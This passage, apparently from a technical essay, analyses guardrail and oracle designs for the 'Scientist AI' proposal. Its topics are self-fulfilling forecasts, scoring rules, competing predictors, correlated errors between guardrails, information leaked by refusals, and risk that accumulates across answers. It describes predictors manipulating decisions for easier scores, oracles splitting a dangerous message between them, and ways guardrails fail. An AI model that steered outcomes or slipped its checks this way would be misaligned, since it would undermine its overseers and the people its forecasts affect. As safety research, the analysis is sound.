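Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose which answer to release, using its audited rules. Acceptable criteria include the predictor's calibration on its fixed training data, its score on the training objective, how closely a forecast satisfies the self-consistency condition, and the predicted probability of the harm event H.

Most of these criteria would not help choose between the startup forecasts. Calibration and training scores measure the predictor, which is the same whichever forecast the scaffold releases, and all three forecasts satisfy the self-consistency condition exactly. Predicted harm is therefore the criterion most likely to determine which forecast is released.

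Sometimes this works well. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. If H is a run on the bank, the scaffold announces 0.1, and few people would object.

But the harm estimate now selects answers as well as vetoing them. It determines which forecast the public hears, and therefore whether the probability of a run is 0.1 or 0.9. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people can audit the scaffold, which is also why they accept the veto.

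That is a reasonable defence, but it weakens their claim that H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. Suppose H for the startup is "the company's product injures a customer". A failed company has few customers, so a forecast of 0.1 has the lowest predicted harm. The scaffold announces 0.1 and the company probably fails, even if the risk of injury was far too small for the guardrail to block any of the three forecasts.

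The scaffold can steer the outcome even more if it accepts approximate solutions, as the 2026 design allows. In the bank example, depositors follow the forecast so closely that a forecast of q differs from the resulting probability by only 0.1 × |q − 0.50|. If the scaffold tolerates a difference of 0.01, it can choose any forecast from 0.40 to 0.60. If it tolerates 0.05, it can choose any forecast at all, and announcing 0 gives the lowest predicted harm. Auditors would therefore need to check the tolerance as carefully as the rule for breaking ties.

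### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig tries to remove the choice of which answer to release. His oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

The rule needs a version of self-consistency that applies to sets. Requiring only that the actual probability be somewhere in the set after the oracle announces it is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, but the founder learns nothing from it.

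Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow an answer down. A founder who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe 0.9 and act on that. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of C, and f(C′) is the probability of the event if readers treat C′ as the answer. C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on some subset of C. One of these subsets is the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer, so C always contains the no-information baseline.

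Several sets can satisfy this condition, but one of them is always contained in all the others. The oracle reports this set, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. It exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because adding members to a set can only add to the possible reactions. To find it, the oracle starts from the empty set and adds the probability that follows a refusal. It then adds the reactions to every subset of what it has so far, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Sometimes the values only approach a limit, which the oracle must also include. If the answer has no influence on the event, the result is the ordinary single probability.

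This can take a lot of computation. A set with 20 members has more than a million subsets, and the predictor would have to estimate how people react to each one.

Heitzig's remedy is to allow only intervals as answers. He proves that the smallest strongly self-consistent interval is then easy to find, provided that:

- the actual probability changes continuously with a single-number forecast, and never falls when the forecast rises; and
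- announcing a range of values never leads to a probability outside the range that those values would produce if announced one at a time.

Under these conditions, one end of the interval is the probability after a refusal. The other end is the self-consistent answer that someone would reach by starting from that probability and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

For the bank, the corrections climb from 0.10 towards 0.50, so the interval is 0.10 to 0.50. If the oracle rounds each new endpoint outwards to two decimal places, it reaches this interval in 20 steps. The bank's formula is continuous and always rising, but it covers only single forecasts, so we have to assume that depositors react no more strongly to a range than to its worst value. This assumption would fail if the uncertainty itself frightened them.

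The startup example breaks the same condition. Heitzig supposes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 0.40, which is also the probability after a refusal. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because corrections that start from 0.40 lead down to 0.1.

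A second version of the rule also requires the set to include every self-consistent single number. For the startup, this gives 0.10 to 0.90, which favours no outcome but is much less informative. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision. The designers have to make it, but they can make it once, in advance, without knowing which founders will benefit.

The interval also leaves a choice to readers. Nobody knows in advance which part of "0.10 to 0.50" depositors will act on, and the guardrail's verdict depends on it:

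| Depositors act on | Probability of failure | Excess log-odds | Verdict with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower end, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.38 | Release |
| The midpoint, 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.44 | Refuse |
| The upper end, 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.20 | Refuse |

The predictor therefore has to estimate how depositors will read the interval. It will have little evidence for this, because outcomes show only how people reacted to reports the system released. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

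### Release, abstain or defer

Sets may be more useful inside the guardrail, where the public never sees them. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail with a range of harm estimates could look at the upper end and choose between releasing the answer, abstaining and deferring. He doesn't give exact thresholds, but one way to set them would be:

- Release the answer if the upper end of the estimated excess harm is below α.
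- Abstain if even the lower end is at least α.
- Defer to a human reviewer if α falls between the two.

For the earlier question about which gate of a dam would fail first, the weighted average of the three theories gave an excess of 1.75, so a guardrail with an α of 2 released the answer. But the excess under the individual theories ranges from 0, if every potential attacker already knows the answer, to 6.06, if an attacker is waiting for this detail. With the interval rule, the guardrail would instead pass the question to a reviewer, who could ask the dam's engineers whether they have repaired the gate.

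This takes the reviewer's time, and if most intervals are wide, she will see most of the questions. A single far-fetched theory can also set the upper end of an interval, so designers would still need a cut-off for which theories count as plausible, like the one in the 2024 harm bounds.

### Why accuracy rewards don't produce self-consistent answers

Rewarding the oracle for accuracy generally doesn't lead it to a self-consistent answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show this for an expert who knows how the outcome depends on her forecast and picks the forecast with the highest expected score. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that an honest forecast uniquely maximises when forecasts have no influence), there are cases with exactly one self-consistent answer in which a different answer scores better.

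Such cases are also the norm. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. The result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The bank is an extreme example. Under squared error, forecasts of 0 and 1 share the lowest average penalty, while the self-consistent forecast of 0.50 has the highest, 0.25. A forecast of 0 differs by only 0.05 from the probability it produces, but it is as far as a forecast can be from the self-consistent one. A small error is therefore poor evidence that an oracle isn't steering the outcome.

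Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. They attempted 1,000 runs and stopped 52 that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.100 from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between the five probabilities. These are toy models with an expert who optimises perfectly, so they show how large the errors could be rather than what a real system would do.

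If designers know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the outcome, they can choose a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions that brings the best forecast as close to self-consistency as they want. But the rule will penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With as much influence as in the bank example, one such rule can keep the error below about 0.007, but it penalises a small misreport near two-thirds about 40,000 times as heavily as one near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee.

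When several answers are self-consistent, even a rule that works for yes-or-no questions gives the expert an incentive to report either the highest or the lowest, which for the startup means 0.9 or 0.1.

Changing the training procedure is more promising. Developers can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while they adjust the forecast, then update the probabilities and repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a self-consistent answer. Training never rewards the system for preferring one such answer to another, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. For the startup, training that starts at 0.70 ends at 0.1, and training that starts at 0.85 ends at 0.9. For the bank it always ends at 0.50, which a guardrail with an α of 1 blocks.

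### Two predictors in competition

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible reaction to the forecast. The hospital could ask for the patient's risk of death with extra care and her risk without it. The honest answers are 20 percent and 90 percent, and neither becomes wrong when the doctors act on them.

A predictor rewarded for accuracy still has an incentive to lie. The hospital can check only the prediction for the treatment it gives, and the patient's outcome is easier to predict at a 90 percent risk than at a 20 percent risk. Hudson points out that the predictor therefore scores best by claiming that extra care would raise the patient's risk above 90 percent. The doctors then withhold the care, and the predictor scores well for its accurate forecast of 90 percent.

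Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each one with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If the doctors choose the more predictable treatment, the outcome becomes easier for every predictor to forecast, so none gains an advantage.

Suppose two predictors both claim that extra care leads to a 95 percent risk of death. If one switches to the honest figure of 20 percent, and the hospital acts on the more hopeful prediction for each treatment, the patient gets the care. The honest predictor then has an average squared error of 0.16, while the other has 0.72, so lying together is unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor could gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only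 this kind of competition achieves that result.

An earlier version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), describes experiments in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision-maker. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved, and the decision-maker got better results. Competition between two different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

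The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which is unlikely in practice. The predictors also have little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. The list of actions has to be detailed enough, because if a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence which dish she orders. Longer lists need more comparisons, but the number grows slowly. Hudson's search method can find the best of about 1,000 actions in ten rounds.

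The bank is a harder case because thousands of depositors react to the forecast, and none of them chooses the overall reaction. The method would suit a regulator better, since she could ask how likely the bank is to fail if she guarantees its deposits and if she doesn't. But Bengio and colleagues couldn't use the method to train their predictor, because it rewards predictors according to what happens after someone acts on their answers. The 2026 design excludes such training signals even when competition removes the incentive to steer the outcome.

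## Can one model both give answers and judge their harm?

A guardrail needs an estimate of what people will do with an answer. That estimate can come from the predictor that produced the answer or from a separate model. Using the same predictor makes everything that went into the answer available for judging its harm, while a separate model may catch the predictor's mistakes.

The Scientist AI papers allow one instance of the system to do both jobs or a second instance to judge harm. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second instance judge the first one's answer to add redundancy when the stakes are high. They don't specify whether the second instance is a copy or was trained separately. This matters because a copy with no memory of earlier queries can never disagree with the original about harm.

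In the 2026 design, a guardrail is any Scientist AI predictor that estimates the risks of candidate outputs, so it could be separate from the predictor that gives the answers. But the formulas and the main safety theorem use one predictor, Q, for both the answer and the harm estimates.

### One mistake in two places

Suppose Q wrongly estimates that banks like the one in our example fail half the time, whatever anyone announces. It then forecasts a 0.50 probability of failure. When asked about harm, it also estimates that probability at 0.50, whether the scaffold releases the forecast or abstains. The excess log-odds are zero, so a guardrail with any positive threshold α releases the forecast, and the bank's real probability of failure rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

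The same mistake produced the alarming forecast and disabled the check on it. A separate guardrail with the right formula would have calculated an excess of 2.20 and blocked the forecast at an α of 1.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training should very rarely produce a predictor that causes serious harm in this way. They write the risk that Q adds behind its guardrail, compared with constant abstention, as

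a(Q) = logit P(H | D, do(guarded Q)) − logit P(H | D, do(always abstain))

Here P(H | D, …) is the exact posterior probability of harm given the training data D. A negative difference counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than A_safe, a limit that the designers set on the added risk from the whole deployment. (The threshold α applies to one answer at a time.)

The definition uses the exact posterior, so Q's own harm estimates don't determine whether Q is dangerous. In the bank example, Q estimates that its forecast adds no risk, but if the posterior has the right formula, a(Q) is 2.20 and Q is dangerous for any A_safe below that.

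The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, so predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall. The limit is the product of two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
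- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band at the start, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof is short. Write ν₀ for probabilities at the start of training and νₜ for probabilities after t steps. Adding up over the bands B gives

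νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) × νₜ(B)

The definition of C_bad bounds νₜ(dangerous | B) by C_bad × ν₀(dangerous | B), which is at most C_bad × R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The band probabilities νₜ(B) add up to 1, so the whole sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Training moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones. The proof allows any amount of this movement and restricts only what happens within each band.

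### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

The paper's case for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what released answers bring about. Such training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if the features it responds to, such as the size of the gradients, happen to be distinctive in dangerous predictors. The paper suggests checking this by comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether such features reveal which ones are dangerous.

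R_shell is harder to investigate. A trained network has a much lower loss than almost any random one, so random sampling would almost never find a network in the bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics and searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

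The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, Q approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. We can conclude little from this about a network whose training stops early. Both arguments also depend on the posterior itself staying within A_safe over a whole series of answers.

### Ten thousand mistakes, or one

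The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot and a Scientist AI predictor that acts as a guardrail, screening the chatbot's replies. The harm event H is severe mental-health harm to a group of users who were healthy at the start. The example assumes that harming one user takes 100 replies that each make her a little more vulnerable, all of which the guardrail wrongly passes. Harming 100 users would then take 10,000 mistakes.

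Suppose that 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band would make any particular one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale. They note that the 1 percent is made up and that the theorem does not assume the mistakes are independent. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of mistakes, however those mistakes are related.

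But the number is so tiny because we assumed the mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that one predictor in a thousand has a fault that makes it treat every politely worded reply as harmless, and that this corrupts all 10,000 judgements. The share of predictors that make every mistake is then at least 0.001, however many judgements we add.

This fault would be hard to spot from individual judgements. If 1 percent of predictors still get any given judgement wrong, the fault accounts for only a tenth of those errors. Errors on any two judgements have a correlation of about 0.10, yet the fault raises the share of predictors that get every judgement wrong from 10^−20,000 to 0.001.

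Shared faults seem plausible because a neural network uses the same weights for every judgement. Bengio and colleagues expect errors across many outputs to change a predictor's loss, which would tend to put it in a different band. That doesn't help the main theorem, because R_shell is the largest share in any band, including bands that training quickly leaves. A refined version in the appendix avoids this problem by weighting each band by the probability that training is in it.

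The appendix also replaces the raw number of mistakes that harm requires with the effective number of *independent* mistakes. In the counter-illustration, this reduces the count from 10,000 to one. The appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along "flat directions", meaning changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss. A fault that shows up only in long, emotional conversations could lie along a flat direction if training rarely covers such conversations.

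The argument also doesn't cover every kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that require many mistakes or very large ones, and exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated errors. A single wrong harm estimate is enough to release the forecast of 0.50 for the bank.

### A separate guardrail

A separate guardrail removes some of the circularity in the single-predictor design. When one predictor does both jobs, its model of the world has to include its own released answers. A separate guardrail can model the forecast as another system's announcement. It has to predict how depositors will react to that announcement, but it doesn't need to model itself making it. It would still have to consider its own influence if depositors treated a refusal as bad news.

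A separate guardrail can also correct some of the first predictor's mistakes. Two networks that start from different random weights may approximate the posterior badly in different places. If the posterior assigns the right risks to the bank and only the first network gets them wrong, the second can block the forecast.

The guardrail can't help in the same way when the posterior itself is wrong. For example, if the training data leave out the announcements that caused past bank failures, both predictors may learn that such banks fail half the time even without an announcement, and the guardrail will approve the first predictor's forecast of 0.50. More computing power only brings the two predictors closer to the same wrong estimate. Neither predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem relies on the same posterior.

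Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave open whether it holds when several interact. That question arises as soon as a separate guardrail is added, because the guardrail is a second predictor. An answering predictor might be safe with one guardrail and dangerous with another, so the definition of "dangerous" would have to apply to pairs. Interaction can also create new problems, as it did for the two counterfactual oracles that learned to predict each other's influence.

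### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Nobody has yet measured how similar the errors of two Scientist AI predictors would be. The closest evidence comes from large language models, which developers often use to judge other models' work.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the questions and adjusting for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy.

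Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. When the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41 percent. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

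*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, while 33 percent would be expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

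Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying a guardrail from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

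Choosing a weaker model as the guardrail may make its errors differ more from the answering model's, but a weak guardrail could also miss dangers it doesn't understand. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with judges, which underrated models more accurate than themselves because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

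n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n is about 2.18. Adding judges whose errors were correlated to the same degree could never raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge.

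*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges that chose the better answer in each of 1,133 pairs. Together, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The paper also compares two judges that differed only in their training seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is the closest comparison to a "second instance" from another training run, although both judges were fine-tuned versions of Qwen.

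As an illustration, suppose that two guardrails each miss 1 percent of harmful answers, and that an answer reaches the public only if both miss it. The probability that both miss a harmful answer is 0.01² + φ × 0.01 × 0.99:

| Correlation between the guardrails' errors | Harmful answers that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.24 (average for different models) | About 1 in 400 |
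| 0.38 (different training seeds) | About 1 in 260 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 in 100 |

Even the pair of guardrails with different seeds lets through fewer harmful answers than a single guardrail, so a second check is still worth having. But the pair lets through almost 40 times as many as it would if the two guardrails failed independently.

These numbers come from exam questions and judgements about text, and errors in forecasting rare harms may be correlated more strongly or more weakly. Most language models learn from similar text, whereas a Scientist AI would train from scratch on data that separate claims from facts. Pairing a Scientist AI with an ordinary language model might therefore give more varied errors than pairing two language models. A different design does not guarantee this, however, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between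 language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its data could not distinguish between several explanations, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

### Testing whether a guardrail is independent enough

A useful test would measure how often the guardrail misses the harmful answers that the first predictor also misses. Suppose a guardrail misses 1 percent of all harmful answers, but 40 percent of those that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Its overall miss rate is low, but it fails much more often in the cases where the system depends on it.

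Testers would need harmful answers whose effects they already know, from historical records or simulations. They should also check whether shared errors merely reflect difficult cases. Kohli did this by grouping items of similar difficulty and shuffling each judge's errors within each group. In 10,000 shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.060 and never reached the observed 0.391, so difficulty alone could not explain the shared errors.

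A guardrail can be independent enough even if its mistakes are somewhat correlated with the predictor's, but designers need to decide how many shared misses they can accept. To show with 95 percent confidence that the guardrail misses fewer than 1 percent of the predictor's mistakes, they would have to test it on about 300 of those mistakes and see it catch every one. If the predictor underestimates the harm of 1 in 100 harmful answers, finding 300 such mistakes would take about 30,000 harmful test cases.

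Even a test this large can't reveal a danger that is missing from both the training data and the test cases. Designers could estimate how serious this problem is by, for example, removing all records of bank runs from both models' training data, then testing both on forecasts known to have caused runs. If both models allow those forecasts, the designers could restore the records for the guardrail alone and train it again. If the guardrail then blocks forecasts that the other model allows, training the two models on different data provides some of the protection that a second training run on the same data could not.

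## What does checking answers one at a time miss?

A guardrail whose harm estimates are all correct can still do harm. It checks each answer separately and treats a refusal as having no effect, but people notice refusals and draw conclusions from them. The effects of many answers can also add up, even if each one is nearly harmless.

### What readers learn from a refusal

Suppose that 5 percent of banks are fragile, and that the system refuses to forecast for 90 percent of fragile banks and 2 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 banks, it refuses for 45 of the 50 fragile banks and 19 of the 950 sound ones. A depositor who knows these rates and learns that the system refused to forecast for her bank should conclude that the chance it is fragile is 45/64, or about 70 percent.

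Keeping the rule secret would only delay this, because anyone could estimate the refusal rates by recording refusals and checking which of those banks later got into trouble.

Privacy researchers know the same problem from databases, and Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2014) describe it in *Denials leak information*. Suppose a company's database gives the highest salary in any group of staff, but must not reveal what any one person earns. Someone learns that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carla is £90,000, and then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Ben. If the answer is lower than £90,000, it would reveal that Carla earns £90,000, so the database refuses. But if the database refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals her salary too.

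### Why the harm measure can hide this

The excess log-odds of harm are measured relative to abstaining, so a refusal has an excess of zero by definition, however much harm it does.

Suppose depositors react to a refusal as they would to a forecast of 0.50. The bank would have failed with probability 0.10 if nobody had asked about it, but now it fails with probability 0.50. The refusal has added 2.20 to the log-odds of failure, and the guardrail does not count this increase.

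If the predictor accounts for how depositors react to refusals, the guardrail also becomes more lenient. Announcing 0.50 is then no worse than refusing, so the guardrail releases that forecast. With a threshold α of 1, it blocks only forecasts above about 0.76, rather than those above about 0.20. If the predictor doesn't account for the reaction, the guardrail still blocks the forecast of 0.50, and its refusal does the same damage.

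This can get worse over time. Suppose depositors treat each refusal as the mildest forecast that the guardrail currently blocks, and developers regularly retrain the predictor on depositors' recent reactions. At first, the guardrail blocks forecasts above 0.20, so depositors treat a refusal as a forecast of 0.20. This makes refusing riskier, so after retraining the guardrail allows forecasts up to 0.45. Further retraining raises the cut-off to 0.71, 0.90 and 0.99, after which the guardrail blocks nothing. Real depositors wouldn't reason so precisely, but the example shows that correct harm estimates can gradually disable the check.

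Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that other cases need separate analysis. A system that takes actions needs a cautious default for when the guardrail rejects a proposal, since doing nothing may not be safe.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig gives a refusal its own effect on the event, which is more realistic than assuming a refusal has none. But he calls the probability after a refusal the "no-information baseline", and that name is accurate only if refusals carry no information.

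Heitzig's oracle avoids the problem because it always reports at least the baseline and never refuses. If designers put it behind a guardrail that did refuse, the baseline could move. The bank's baseline would rise from 0.10 to 0.50 if depositors reacted to a refusal as they would to a forecast of 0.50. The oracle's interval for the bank would then shrink from the range 0.10 to 0.50 to the single number 0.50.

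### Refusing whole classes of question

In simulatable auditing, a database avoids leaking information through its refusals by basing them only on what the person asking already knows, namely her questions and the earlier replies. She could have predicted such a refusal herself, so she learns nothing new from it. In the salary example, the database would refuse the question about Ann and Ben whatever the true answer was.

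The equivalent for banks is to refuse every question about whether a particular bank will fail. A refusal then leaves the probability that the bank is fragile at 5 percent. Government agencies use the same method when they say they can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists. That answer protects the secret only if they also give it when there is no record.

In the illustration, a blanket rule would block all 936 forecasts that the selective rule allowed, 931 of which were about sound banks. The system could instead refuse to give forecasts for some sound banks at random, but it would have to refuse for 405 of the 950 sound banks to bring the probability that a refused bank is fragile down to 10 percent.

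Designers also have to define the forbidden class before they know the answers. If they added a bank to the class just after the predictor had produced an alarming forecast for it, the addition would be as informative as a refusal.

### Comparing with a question nobody asked

Another remedy is to change the baseline, so that the guardrail compares each option, including refusal, with a world in which nobody asked the question. The table shows both comparisons for the bank, still assuming that depositors react to a refusal as they would to a forecast of 0.50.

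| What the system does | Probability of failure | Log-odds added, compared with refusing | Log-odds added, compared with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces 0.10 | 0.14 | −1.82 | 0.38 |
| Announces 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Refuses | 0.50 | 0 | 2.20 |

The last column includes the harm from refusing, which the usual comparison leaves out. With an α of 1, the guardrail would release 0.10 and block 0.50. But if 0.50 is the scaffold's only answer, the harm from releasing it and the harm from refusing are both above the threshold. The designers would need another option, such as passing the forecast privately to a regulator.

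The 2026 design would also need a way to represent the new comparison. Bengio and colleagues give every possible query one variable for its released answer, so a question the system refused and a question nobody asked can both have the value "no prediction". The context c could distinguish them, but it typically includes the question, so the scaffold would have to build a second context that leaves the question out.

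This comparison also counts effects that the system didn't cause. If a newspaper reports that regulators have asked the system about a bank, depositors may panic before the system replies.

### Limiting how much an answer can carry

The low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, can only choose from a list of answers its designers believe are safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and permit only answers shorter than that.

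People always read this oracle's answers, so an answer can still influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer is the same whether the oracle leaves its reply blank or people read the reply. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The bank is one of these bad cases. Suppose the oracle may only reply "it will survive" or "it will fail", is rewarded for being right, and depositors treat the replies as forecasts of 0 and 1. If nobody reads the reply, "it will survive" is right 90 percent of the time, so it has the higher expected reward. If depositors read it, each reply is right 95 percent of the time, so the reward doesn't favor the reply that keeps the bank open.

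Limiting bandwidth doesn't make refusals safe either. A length limit makes manipulative messages harder to write, as intended, but a single word can still start a bank run. In the illustration with 1,000 banks, learning whether the system refused provides on average less than a fifth of a bit of information about whether a bank is fragile, yet a refusal raises a depositor's estimate of the probability that the bank is fragile from 5 percent to 70 percent.

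A short list does make checking easier. If there are only three possible outputs, including a refusal, designers can estimate each one's effect before anyone asks a question.

### When a harm estimate becomes an answer

People who receive a refusal will often want a reason, and the obvious one to give is the harm estimate. Suppose the system publishes the notice "We withheld this forecast because it would have added 2.20 to the log-odds of failure". A depositor who knows the bank's formula can then work out the forecast that the guardrail blocked. Adding 2.20 to the log-odds of a 0.10 baseline gives a failure probability of 0.50, and only a forecast of 0.50 produces that probability.

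The system should therefore check the notice before releasing it. That check produces another harm estimate, which needs its own check if the system publishes it too. This regress has no natural end as long as the system publishes every estimate.

If a design keeps its harm estimates internal, they don't need checks of their own, because nobody outside sees them. The scaffold can assemble everything it would publish, including any label or explanation, and have the predictor estimate the harm from releasing the whole package. If the estimate is too high, the scaffold sends a refusal that is always worded the same way.

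This works only if the estimate doesn't leak in other ways. For example, if the scaffold replies more slowly when a forecast is close to the threshold, the delay reveals something about the forecast. The people who audit the scaffold are also readers, and one of them might have money in the bank. Designers could let auditors see the estimates only after the month ends, but the auditors would then find mistakes too late to prevent any harm.

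The guardrail's verdict can't stay secret, because the person asking can see whether she got an answer. The harm from revealing it depends on how often the guardrail refuses and for which banks, so it can't be determined by checking a single answer. Designers have to evaluate the refusal policy as a whole, assuming that readers will eventually learn it.

### How small risks add up

The same limitation applies to answers that the guardrail releases. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.001, and that each of 100 answers adds 0.05 to its log-odds. A single answer raises the probability only to about 0.00105, far too small an increase to trigger a guardrail with an α of 1. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5:

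−6.91 + 100 × 0.05 = −1.91

This corresponds to a probability of about 0.13. Every answer passed the guardrail, but together they made the catastrophe about 130 times as likely. If each answer instead added 0.99 to the log-odds, just below the threshold, only seven answers would raise the probability from 0.001 to about 0.50.

The increases don't always simply add up. A hundred articles that repeat one fact may do little more harm than the first. Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as Armstrong and O'Rourke show with two low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask each oracle for half of the answer. If the oracles receive their rewards only after people have read both halves, each can supply half of a dangerous message. The designers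 can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, but not if they can't verify half an answer.

Including earlier queries in the context c helps with split messages. If c includes the fact that half of a dangerous recipe is public, the guardrail can estimate that releasing the other half would add a lot of risk. The earlier queries would have to come from every user, since one person could ask for each half from a different account.

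A record of earlier answers doesn't stop risk from accumulating slowly, because each comparison starts from the risk those answers have already created. After 99 answers, the catastrophe already has a probability of about 0.12 whether or not the system releases the next one. The hundredth answer still adds only 0.05, so the guardrail releases it.

### A limit for the whole series

Bengio and colleagues admit that the rule for individual answers doesn't guarantee that the whole deployment stays within A_safe, the separate limit on its added risk, even if the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior exactly. Designers have to check or assume that the limit holds for the particular harm and deployment. If the posterior itself exceeds the limit, it counts as dangerous, and better training brings the predictor closer to it.

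This limit uses a different baseline, a system that refuses every question. Readers would eventually learn that such a system's refusals carry no information. Harm from selective refusals can therefore count towards A_safe, although the check on individual answers misses it. Neither measure counts the harm from withholding a useful warning, because a system that always refuses would have withheld it too.

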